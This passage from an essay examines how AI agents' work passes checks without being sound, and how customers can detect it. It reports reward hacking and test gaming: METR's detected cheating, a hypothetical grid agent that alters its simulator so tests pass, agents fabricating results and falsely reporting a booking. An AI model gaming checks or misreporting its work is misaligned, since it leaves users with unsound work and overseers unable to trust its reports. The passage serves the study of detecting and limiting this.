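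Mahmoud and colleagues report one encouraging result. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end, while the one trained with the weak judge peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. Other experiments on overoptimization show the same rise and fall as the weak-judge model. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a coverage score taken from HealthBench rose while appropriateness fell sharply, so the strong-judge model's improvement may not mean better medical advice.

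### Finished papers that did not answer the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model can handle. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce a publishable paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers, and were therefore experts on the questions, graded the results.

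The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checks, and typeset complete papers. The graders praised the literature reviews and thought the initial ideas resembled their own. But they gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them. After a few signals failed to detect changes in the data, one agent concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader called "a huge leap".

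These papers had real content. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. In five cases, a helper agent made up or distorted a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught every one. The difference from the reports that Zhang and colleagues examined may come from the newer model, the instructions, or the agents' ability to run the experiments they described.

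The agents responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of doing better work. They obtained reviews from other AI systems over 15 rounds of revision, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, yet both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The longer list of limitations was honest, and a careful reader would once have taken such a list as a sign of a careful study, but it did nothing to answer the research question.

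The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, including hand-picked test cases. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all the faults similar weight. An unweighted rubric has the same defect because it counts every criterion equally.

The agents' papers also failed some of the easy criteria. Both ran over the conference's nine-page limit, and they cited 36 and 16 sources where the original papers cited 69 and 52. A director counting pages and references would have rejected them for the wrong reasons.

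The study covers only two questions, so it can't show how often agents fail in this way. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions by their own methods. No person attempted either question in six days. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent improved on the first attempt by finding a dataset with real changes, but it made most of the same mistakes. All the agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result.

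## Do more capable agents close the gap?

The housing charity's director could blame false passes on weak agents and wait for better ones. A weak agent may pad its reference list because it can't do the research. A stronger agent can do the research and may also work out that she asked for 30 sources because she wanted somebody to read widely before advising her. It would then check that each source supports its sentence, even though the contract doesn't require it. In SpecBench, the stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and held-out tests.

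The same improvement can also make false passes more common. An agent that understands the contract better can find more ways, and more convincing ones, to meet it without doing the work. Where a weak agent might cite a survey that doesn't exist, a strong one might cite a real survey and leave out that it covered only owner-occupied houses. METR's study of maintainers found weak evidence that newer models were improving faster on the tests than in the maintainers' judgement.

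Both effects can occur in the same agent. In Gans's three-draft example, 2% of the agent's reports were padded, and the reports that met the charity's pass mark of 0.6 averaged 0.880 in quality. Suppose a stronger agent writes a sound report 80% of the time, a thin one 10% and a padded one 10%. Its first drafts are better on average (0.82 against 0.743), but its accepted reports are worse (0.844 against 0.880) because one in nine is padded instead of about one in 25. If the share of padded reports had stayed at 2%, the average for accepted reports would have risen to 0.888. The quality of accepted work therefore depends on whether sound work or convincing padding grows faster.

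### A proof that capability can do harm

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the pessimistic argument. In its model, a true reward function scores outcomes between −1 and 1 according to a designer's preferences. She can't write all of her preferences down, so she gives the agent a proxy reward that carries only some information about them. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward is consequentialist, meaning it depends on the outcome and not on the agent's actions. A minimum of 30 sources is a criterion of this kind, but a rule that the writer must read each source before citing it is not.

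Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V* set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result from a plan chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. They expect this to be useless but harmless, like a robot with random settings that falls over and stays there. The lower baseline is the result when a very capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, which they expect to be much worse.

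They prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if the proxy carries at least

(1/*p*) × *D*(*V*, *W*)

bits of information about the true reward. Here *W* is the average result of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. For each outcome, one can ask how likely a capable agent is to bring it about on purpose, averaged over possible environments, and *p* is the highest of these probabilities. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

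*D*(*V*, *W*) = *V* log₂(*V*/*W*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *W*)).

With made-up values of 0.5 for *V* and 0.01 for *W*, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The bound includes the factor 1/*p* because any particular good outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to identify many.

But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photo files. The requirement becomes impractical only if good outcomes are far rarer than in this example. Marklund and colleagues think they are, because an outcome of a coding agent's work includes every later request, log and test result. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them. These are rough guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

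The result also depends on strict conditions. The designer must fix the proxy in advance, and the agent must find the plan that maximizes it. Knowing which outcomes are possible must give no information about which are good. The value of each outcome must also be independent of the value of every other. This is hard to accept, since a director who dislikes one padded report will probably dislike the next. A second theorem allows groups of equally good outcomes, but knowing the value of one group still can't help predict the value of another. Marklund and colleagues argue that allowing such groups would hardly reduce the requirement, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

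The theorem assumes that the agent pursues the proxy and not the purpose behind it, so it doesn't answer the optimistic argument. Marklund and colleagues also point out that developers often stop training a system before customers use it. Such a system isn't explicitly maximizing a reward as it works, although it may behave as if it were.

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward rises while the risk of a major blackout grows. A weak agent would be unlikely to cause this, because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew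 of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

They also prove that limited capability can make an imperfect proxy useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent with a penalty for moving away from its default behaviour, which leads to the same exponential rule as in Gans's model of training. Some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will then beat the harmless baseline, however little information the designer can convey, as long as plans that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ.

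The source count may have worked for consultants because their ability to fake it was limited. However, the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, not that the charity's source count is such a proxy or how much pressure is too much. The model also equates capability with pressure, whereas a very capable agent that stops at 30 sources applies little pressure.

### Security fixes by three generations of models

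Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured the gap for three successive Claude models in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They had an agent fix 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects. Each bug came with an input or short program that triggered it, and the usual check is whether the crash stops. The researchers also ran tests that the agent never saw, which the maintainers had written when they fixed the bug themselves.

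One of the bugs was in range(), a function in the web programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The function crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. A defensive fix adds a check where the crash occurred and rejects the endpoints unless both are text. The crash stops and the project's existing tests still pass, but the function now also rejects a number paired with a digit stored as text, which it should accept. The maintainers' new test includes that case.

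| | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash stops | 77.7% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Maintainers' tests pass | 43.8% | 48.2% | 60.7% |
| Gap in percentage points | 33.9 | 36.6 | 29.5 |
| Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the maintainers' tests | 43.7% | 43.2% | 32.7% |

The gap widened slightly and then narrowed. From the oldest model to the newest, the pass rate on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 points, while the crash-stopping rate rose by 12.5. Le and colleagues write that results on the maintainers' tests improved much more slowly than crash-stopping, and their description fits better if one counts failures. The number of bugs that still crashed fell by 56%, from 25 to 11, while the number that failed the maintainers' tests fell by 30%, from 63 to 44.

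A customer who accepts every patch that stops the crash would get fewer false passes from Opus 4.7 than from Sonnet 4.0, but the check would be less informative. With Sonnet 4.0, 44% of all patches passed the maintainers' tests, compared with 56% of those that stopped the crash. With Opus 4.7, the rates were 61% and 67%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better model rather than the check.

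A better model narrowed the gap between stopping the crash and passing the maintainers' tests, while showing the agent how to trigger the bug widened it. Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the bug for each of the 62 bugs in Go programs. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. Moving from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 on all 112 bugs produced 14 more patches that stopped the crash and 19 more that passed the maintainers' tests.

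The narrowing is weak evidence for the optimistic argument. Le and colleagues ran each model once, and the newest model's gap is only five patches smaller than the oldest's. The newest model comes from Anthropic's more expensive Opus line, so the models differ in more than generation. The bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The maintainers' tests can miss faults and may reject valid fixes. No people attempted the same bugs under the same conditions, so the study can't show how many human fixes would have failed.

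### A score that depends on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software, and the time-horizon estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

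| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An example with made-up numbers shows why the three methods differ. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks. It solves 30 honestly, passes 30 by cheating, and fails 40. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 43% if they are left out, and 60% if they count as successes. Only the last figure is above the 50% mark that defines the time horizon. Nobody knows how many of the 30 cheating attempts could have succeeded honestly, so 30% may be too low as a measure of the model's ability, and 60% is probably too high. A customer who looked only at passes would accept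 60 results, half of them unsound.

METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not much more capable than other leading models, which makes the 270-hour figure hard to accept. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having noticed the cheating.

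The high rate of detected cheating fits the pessimistic argument, but it comes from one model, and METR thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence the rate. A lower rate in a later model would also be hard to interpret. METR says it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

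### Bug reports and pull requests in open-source projects

The strongest case for optimism comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. A person who could describe a flaw in detail and name the functions involved had usually read the code, but a chatbot can produce the same detail without finding a flaw. A talk by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, summarized in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, describes reports with invented vulnerabilities and made-up function names. Stenberg closed the payment scheme after the share of useful reports fell below one in twenty.

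According to LWN, he had tried other remedies before closing it. He required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day.

By April 2026, almost every report still involved AI, but the project was no longer receiving worthless ones. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many more of the others identified real bugs that weren't security flaws. This is good evidence because the maintainers judged each report by investigating the code, not by how convincing it looked.

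Better tools may not be the whole explanation, because the payments had stopped on 1 February, which gave people less reason to submit dubious reports. But when Stenberg asked other projects, maintainers of more than two dozen, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. Those projects hadn't all dropped a payment scheme that winter, so better tools probably account for much of the change. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, though, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March that some projects were getting hundreds of bug reports at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about them.

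The better reports also created more work. By May, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. If about the same share of reports was confirmed as in 2024, the maintainers had to investigate four to five times as many that turned out not to describe a vulnerability.

In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong because its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but the maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. They had become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% isn't directly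 comparable with April's figure.

Maintainers are less positive about pull requests. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, published in October 2026. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work, and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. In those larger projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Reviewers increasingly see code that looks clean at first but lacks proper tests or doesn't fit the rest of the program.

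These figures are impressions, and the survey gives no comparable estimate for low-quality work that people wrote without AI. Contributors gave a more favourable account. Six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

The survey covers whatever tools people use, including weak ones, so it doesn't show what the most capable agents produce. The kind of work may matter too. Maintainers can often settle whether a reported flaw exists by reproducing it, and an agent can do the same before sending the report. But a pull request also has to fit a design that the project may never have written down, so an agent has less to check its work against.

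*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) finds that the number of pull requests maintainers flagged as AI slop rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Submissions may have improved after that, but maintainers may also have become less likely to flag slop or less able to recognize it. Most maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing a pull request, and some who did said only that it looked like AI.

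## How can a criterion be made to track quality in agents' work again?

The housing charity's director still has to decide which of the agent's reports to accept, however capable the agent is. If she doesn't know how many of the reports that meet her conditions are unsound, she can have an expert review a random sample. If the agent has fitted its work to a check it can see, she can add one it can't see. If it has skipped the reading that the source count was meant to indicate, she has to check the claims themselves. If it searches too hard for a high score, she can limit the search. Every remedy takes somebody's time, and none works for every failure.

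### Reviewing a sample of accepted work

Suppose the director draws 50 reports at random from those that met all three conditions, and an expert on damp judges 25 sound and 25 unsound. The best estimate is that half of the accepted reports are false passes. The 95% interval for the share of sound reports runs from about 37% to 63%, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. If 100 of 200 reports were sound, the interval would run from about 43% to 57%, so checking four times as many reports roughly halves the uncertainty.

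Precision depends mostly on the number of reviews and hardly on how much work the agent has delivered. If the expert needs half a day per report, 50 reviews take 25 working days. A charity that buys ten reports a year can't do this alone, though it could pool its reports with other charities that use the same agent and contract. For a company that merges thousands of pull requests a month, 50 reviews are a small expense.

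Whether an interval of 37% to 63% is precise enough depends on the decision. Gans describes a choice between accepting a piece of work and asking for another. A sound piece is worth 1, an unsound one does harm *c*, and asking again costs *d*. It follows that the customer should accept only if the chance that the work is sound is at least

(*c* − *d*) / (1 + *c*).

If an unsound report does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, and asking again loses a tenth of a sound report's benefit, accepting a report unread makes sense only when its chance of being sound is at least 78%. The whole interval lies below that, so the director should stop accepting reports unread, and 150 more reviews would be a waste. If harm and benefit were equal, the threshold would be 45%, which is inside the interval, and more reviews would be worth having.

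Reviewing a sample of accepted reports shows how many are unsound. To learn whether the three conditions help, the expert also has to review some reports that failed them. If those are sound as often as the accepted ones, the conditions aren't separating good reports from bad ones.

The estimate applies to one model with one set of instructions and tools. Among the security patches that Le and colleagues tested, the rate of false passes hardly changed between two successive Claude models and then fell by about a quarter with the next. Nobody could have predicted from the first two results when the rate would change. Developers release new models several times a year, and a full sample after each release would take much of an expert's time.

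A smaller sample can show when to repeat the full review. Suppose 80% of accepted reports were sound at the last full review. After each change of model, the expert reads ten newly accepted reports, and the director orders another full review if five or fewer are sound. If the share of sound reports is still 80%, this happens only about 3% of the time. It happens 62% of the time if the share has dropped to 50%, but only 15% of the time if it has dropped to 70%. A customer who can't tell when the developer updates the agent would have to sample at fixed intervals instead.

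The method's most serious weakness is that it assumes the expert's judgement is right. A reviewer as strict as METR's maintainers would find many false passes even in a sample where all the work was good. The charity could correct for this as METR did, by mixing in human work, here consultants' old reports that proved reliable. But each of those also takes half a day to review, and a small human sample adds more uncertainty.

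### Checks the agent never sees

A held-out check works because an agent can only revise its work to match results it knows about. In SpecBench, for example, Codex's table of stored answers was useless on programs that weren't in the table.

The protection weakens as soon as the results affect what the agent does next. Suppose the charity's second link program wrongly passes an unsound report 20% of the time, and the director sends back every report that fails. If the agent can submit up to five unsound reports, and the attempts are independent, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if the agent learns nothing about the program.

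An agent that learns from the results of a hidden check can do better than one that doesn't. For example, if the check has 20 yes-or-no questions and returns the number correct, the agent can change one answer at a time and see whether the number goes up. After about 20 submissions, it will have every answer right without understanding any of the questions.

Leaks can also be accidental. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that tried to improve a program's score on data from Quran recitations. In the first study, the report on failed cases included the identifiers that the program should have returned. For the second, the researchers removed those identifiers and set aside 107 of the 258 examples. They told the agents that hidden examples existed and that memorizing the visible ones would not help, and they scored the final program on the hidden examples without involving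 the agents. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine learning research, describes a subtler leak. If an agent uses the same validation data to guide its search and to choose its final version, its choice becomes increasingly fitted to that data as the search goes on, even if the agent isn't trying to game anything.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate how quickly a held-out set can wear out. In their method, an agent trains a model and submits it, and learns only whether it beat the best one so far. The feedback is a string of yeses and noes, so the final model can depend on the hidden data only through that string. If *N* different strings could have led to the result, the hidden set has *n* examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, then the gap between the hidden score and true performance is at most

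√( ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n* ).

With 5,000 hidden examples, and at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The limit on improvements matters because an agent could solve the 20-item check above even with only yes-or-no feedback.

Few customers have 5,000 hidden checks. With 100, the same formula gives 17 points at the first improvement and 33 at the seventh. These are worst cases, but the formula assumes the hidden checks are a random sample of the situations that matter, and tests written by one engineer seldom are. A customer with a few dozen hidden tests can't rely on them for long if the agent sees the results.

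In practice, the hidden data wore out more slowly than in the worst case. Bertran and colleagues gave research agents running on Claude Opus eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and instructed them neutrally to try a range of approaches. With yes-or-no feedback, the agents found models at least as good as those they found with full scores. The researchers then had another agent summarize each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent with only the summary and the training data largely matched the original performance. A strategy that short can't contain much that is specific to the hidden data.

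The result changed when agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary. The test identified every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It could also help software customers, because a summary of two dozen words could not convey Codex's 2,900-line table.

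Telling an agent to be careful is a weaker remedy than keeping the data from it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) measured the gap between the version an agent chose by its own validation score and the version that actually performed best. It tried several ways to narrow the gap, including strict validation rules in the prompt, but had too little data to tell whether any of them worked.

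For software, writing a second set of tests may take about as long as writing the first, and someone has to keep replacing tests that no longer track quality. For the charity, a program that compares page titles with references would take a day to write. In both cases the held-out check covers only requirements that somebody thought of, as the hidden tests in METR's study did. It can stop an agent from fitting its work to the visible tests, but the customer needs experts to review a sample of the work to find what both sets of tests miss. Held-out checks stay useful longest if the agent learns only whether its work was accepted and the customer limits resubmissions.

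### Auditing the claims in a report

To make it easier to check whether a report's sources support its claims, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents should record which passage supports each claim, which sources contradict it, and what reasoning connects them. They define four measures:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace through the recorded steps to a source.
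- Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

The third measure covers a failure that the citation audits described earlier could miss. A report on damp whose citations are all sound might still say that insulation cures mould, citing a trial that supports this and leaving out two that found the opposite.

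Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable if a reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, the recorded links and the cited sources. They illustrate the need with Sakana's AI Scientist, a system that writes machine learning papers. One of its projects aimed to reduce the resources needed to train a neural network. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, and the paper presented this as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators had to read the code and logs for hours to find the mistake, an effort that Rasheed and colleagues compare to doing the research themselves.

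The paper is a proposal without a user study, so it doesn't measure how long an audit takes with such records. If an expert needed six minutes per claim, she could check ten randomly chosen cited claims in an hour, and the director could accept the report if at most three failed. The table shows how often a report would pass at the error rates reported earlier.

| Share of cited claims that the source doesn't support | Chance of passing the audit |
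|---|---|
| 17% (citation errors of all kinds in medical papers) | 93% |
| 23% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 82% |
| 61% (GPT-5 Mini) | 5% |

The human and machine rates aren't directly comparable, but the table shows that an hour's audit can reliably catch the worst reports, though it can't distinguish a fairly good report from a slightly better one. A stricter rule would backfire, because if the director rejected any report with even one unsupported claim among ten checked, a report as accurate as the average medical paper would fail 84% of the time.

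Rasheed and colleagues answer four objections to such records. They argue that better models won't make the records unnecessary, because a reader needs to know where a claim came from even when it is true. They think ordinary logs are insufficient because a log shows what an agent did but not how the evidence supports its conclusion. They also argue that the records are worth the expense and delay because an undetected mistake is more expensive later, but they don't measure either side of that comparison.

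A harder problem is that the agent writes the records. A neat chain from source to claim is one more visible feature, and an agent can produce it after writing the claim. Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind a claim, which would reward an agent for leaving steps out. The audit avoids most of this if a person picks the claims and opens the sources. The records then only help her find the passage faster, and if they point to the wrong one, the claim fails. Because a random sample may consist mostly of background facts, she should also pick some claims that the recommendations depend on.

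### Learning the rubric from outcomes

An expert can't spend an hour on every report if an agent delivers hundreds, so customers often have a language model judge them. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such a judge harder to fool with RubricForge, a method that learns the rubric from examples of work whose outcome is known.

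The main test used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. The benchmark checks the company's database at the end of each conversation to see whether the agent did what the customer asked. RubricForge starts with a generic rubric, which a small language model uses to judge a few records of past attempts. A model then reads the cases that were judged wrongly and their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric. The program keeps the new rubric if its judgements match the outcomes in a separate set at least as well as those of the best rubric so far. After about 200 judgements, Quinn and colleagues froze the best rubric and tested it on new tasks. They did the same for WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that matches a description.

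The learned rubric for τ-bench includes criteria such as whether the agent completed the request and whether the customer confirmed it. In one test case, the airline's booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't match the price, and the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this attempt with the generic rubric and failed it with the learned one.

| | Generic rubric | Learned rubric |
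|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts that the judge passed, τ-bench | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Failed attempts that the judge passed, WebShop | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |
| Successful attempts that the judge passed, τ-bench | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The improvement on τ-bench is a one-third reduction in passed failures, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as passing failures "about half as often". The whole reduction comes from three airline cases, the only ones on which the two rubrics disagreed. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all three would go the same way about one time in four, and the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.248).

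The last row of the table is worse for a customer, because most of the work the judge accepted was unsound. With the learned rubric, six of the eight attempts it passed had in fact failed, and with the generic rubric, nine of 11 had. Quinn and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting an attempt only leads to a retry, but a judge that rejects eight of ten good attempts causes many retries, and each one gives a bad attempt another chance to pass. Their judge was a small model with 7 billion parameters. A stronger one might do much better with the same rubric, but they leave that for future work.

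The method also needs labelled examples. It needed 111 for τ-bench, where the database supplied the labels automatically. For damp reports, an expert would have to label each one, and 111 reports at half a day each would take about 55 working days. The 50 reports from a recalibration sample could provide some of these examples without extra expert time.

Quinn and colleagues suggest that a rubric based on real outcomes resists Goodhart's law. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the agents never saw the rubric and had no reason to aim at it. An agent that knew the judge looks for a customer's confirmation could ask for one before the booking had gone through. Hiding the rubric and periodically learning a new one from fresh outcomes can postpone the problem, but then the expert has to keep grading.

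### Limiting the search

The remedies so far improve the check, but one can also leave it unchanged and make the agent search less hard. A precise way to do this is quantilization, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss. The agent, called a quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted set of ordinary work. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, worked out the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results.

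In Gans's example with three possible drafts, the padded draft scores highest and makes up 2% of the agent's ordinary output. With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth consists of that 2% and sound drafts that make up another 8% of the output. The agent therefore hands in a padded draft 20% of the time and a sound one 80%, for an average quality of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.80. Always picking the highest-scoring draft would give a quality of 0.4, and the first drafts average 0.743.

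Each draft in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely as before, and no draft's probability increases by a larger factor. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary work, or 1/*q* times in general. Suppose a padded report costs the charity £10,000. Ordinary drafts cost it £200 on average, and the quantilizer's drafts cost it £2,000 on average, which is exactly the limit. The limit holds even if nobody knows which drafts are harmful.

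In this example, the average quality is 0.9 − 0.01/*q* for any *q* between 0.02 and 0.51. It peaks at 0.88 when *q* is 0.51, and when *q* is below about 0.064, it is lower than the average quality of the first drafts. A director who doesn't know how common padded drafts are can't calculate these averages, but a cautious value of *q* such as 0.5 would have been safer than 0.1.

The same tenfold limit applies to picking the best of ten drafts, because a draft with probability *p* turns up among ten at most 10*p* of the time. The quality here is nearly the same, 0.808, so the director could get much of the benefit by limiting the agent to a few drafts, which takes her no time. But these limits become less safe over successive choices, because they multiply. If an agent makes five choices, each from the top tenth, some sequence of choices can become 100,000 times as likely as in ordinary work.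 MIRI mentions that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization guarantees good overall quality. The ordinary work has to be adequate on average, and the score must not underestimate true quality by much. In Gans's example, the sound draft scores 0.62 but has a quality of 0.9. With *q* = 0.1, that underestimate makes Carey's guarantee empty, although the limit on harm still holds.

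Carey also trained quantilizers on people's attempts at three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. Programs that maximized a flawed score did badly on the true one in all three, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 was much better at hopping than simple imitation of people, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

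Similar methods have had modest success. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a verifier to score 75 candidate actions for a robot, then picked one at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top one. The best settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8 to 9 points, from 43.8%, but too much randomness lost most of the gain, and no single setting was best for every kind of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the score of answers that look unlike the model's typical ones, because the scorer is least reliable on those.

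All of these methods assume that ordinary work is mostly acceptable and that the score's worst errors are rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why this matters in an example with five possible outputs. When the score overrated rare, bad outputs, selection first raised the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10. When the score overrated an output that was already common, selection lowered the true reward from the start, so staying close to ordinary work offered no protection.

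The charity would be in that position if the agent habitually padded its drafts. For the weaker agent from earlier, whose drafts are 1% sound, 97% thin and 2% padded, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gives an average quality of 0.59, slightly below the 0.599 of the agent's first drafts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise concludes that reducing the pressure doesn't repair an unreliable score, and recommends both limiting the search and improving the score. The director needs an expert to read some of the agent's ordinary work to find out whether it is worth staying close to.
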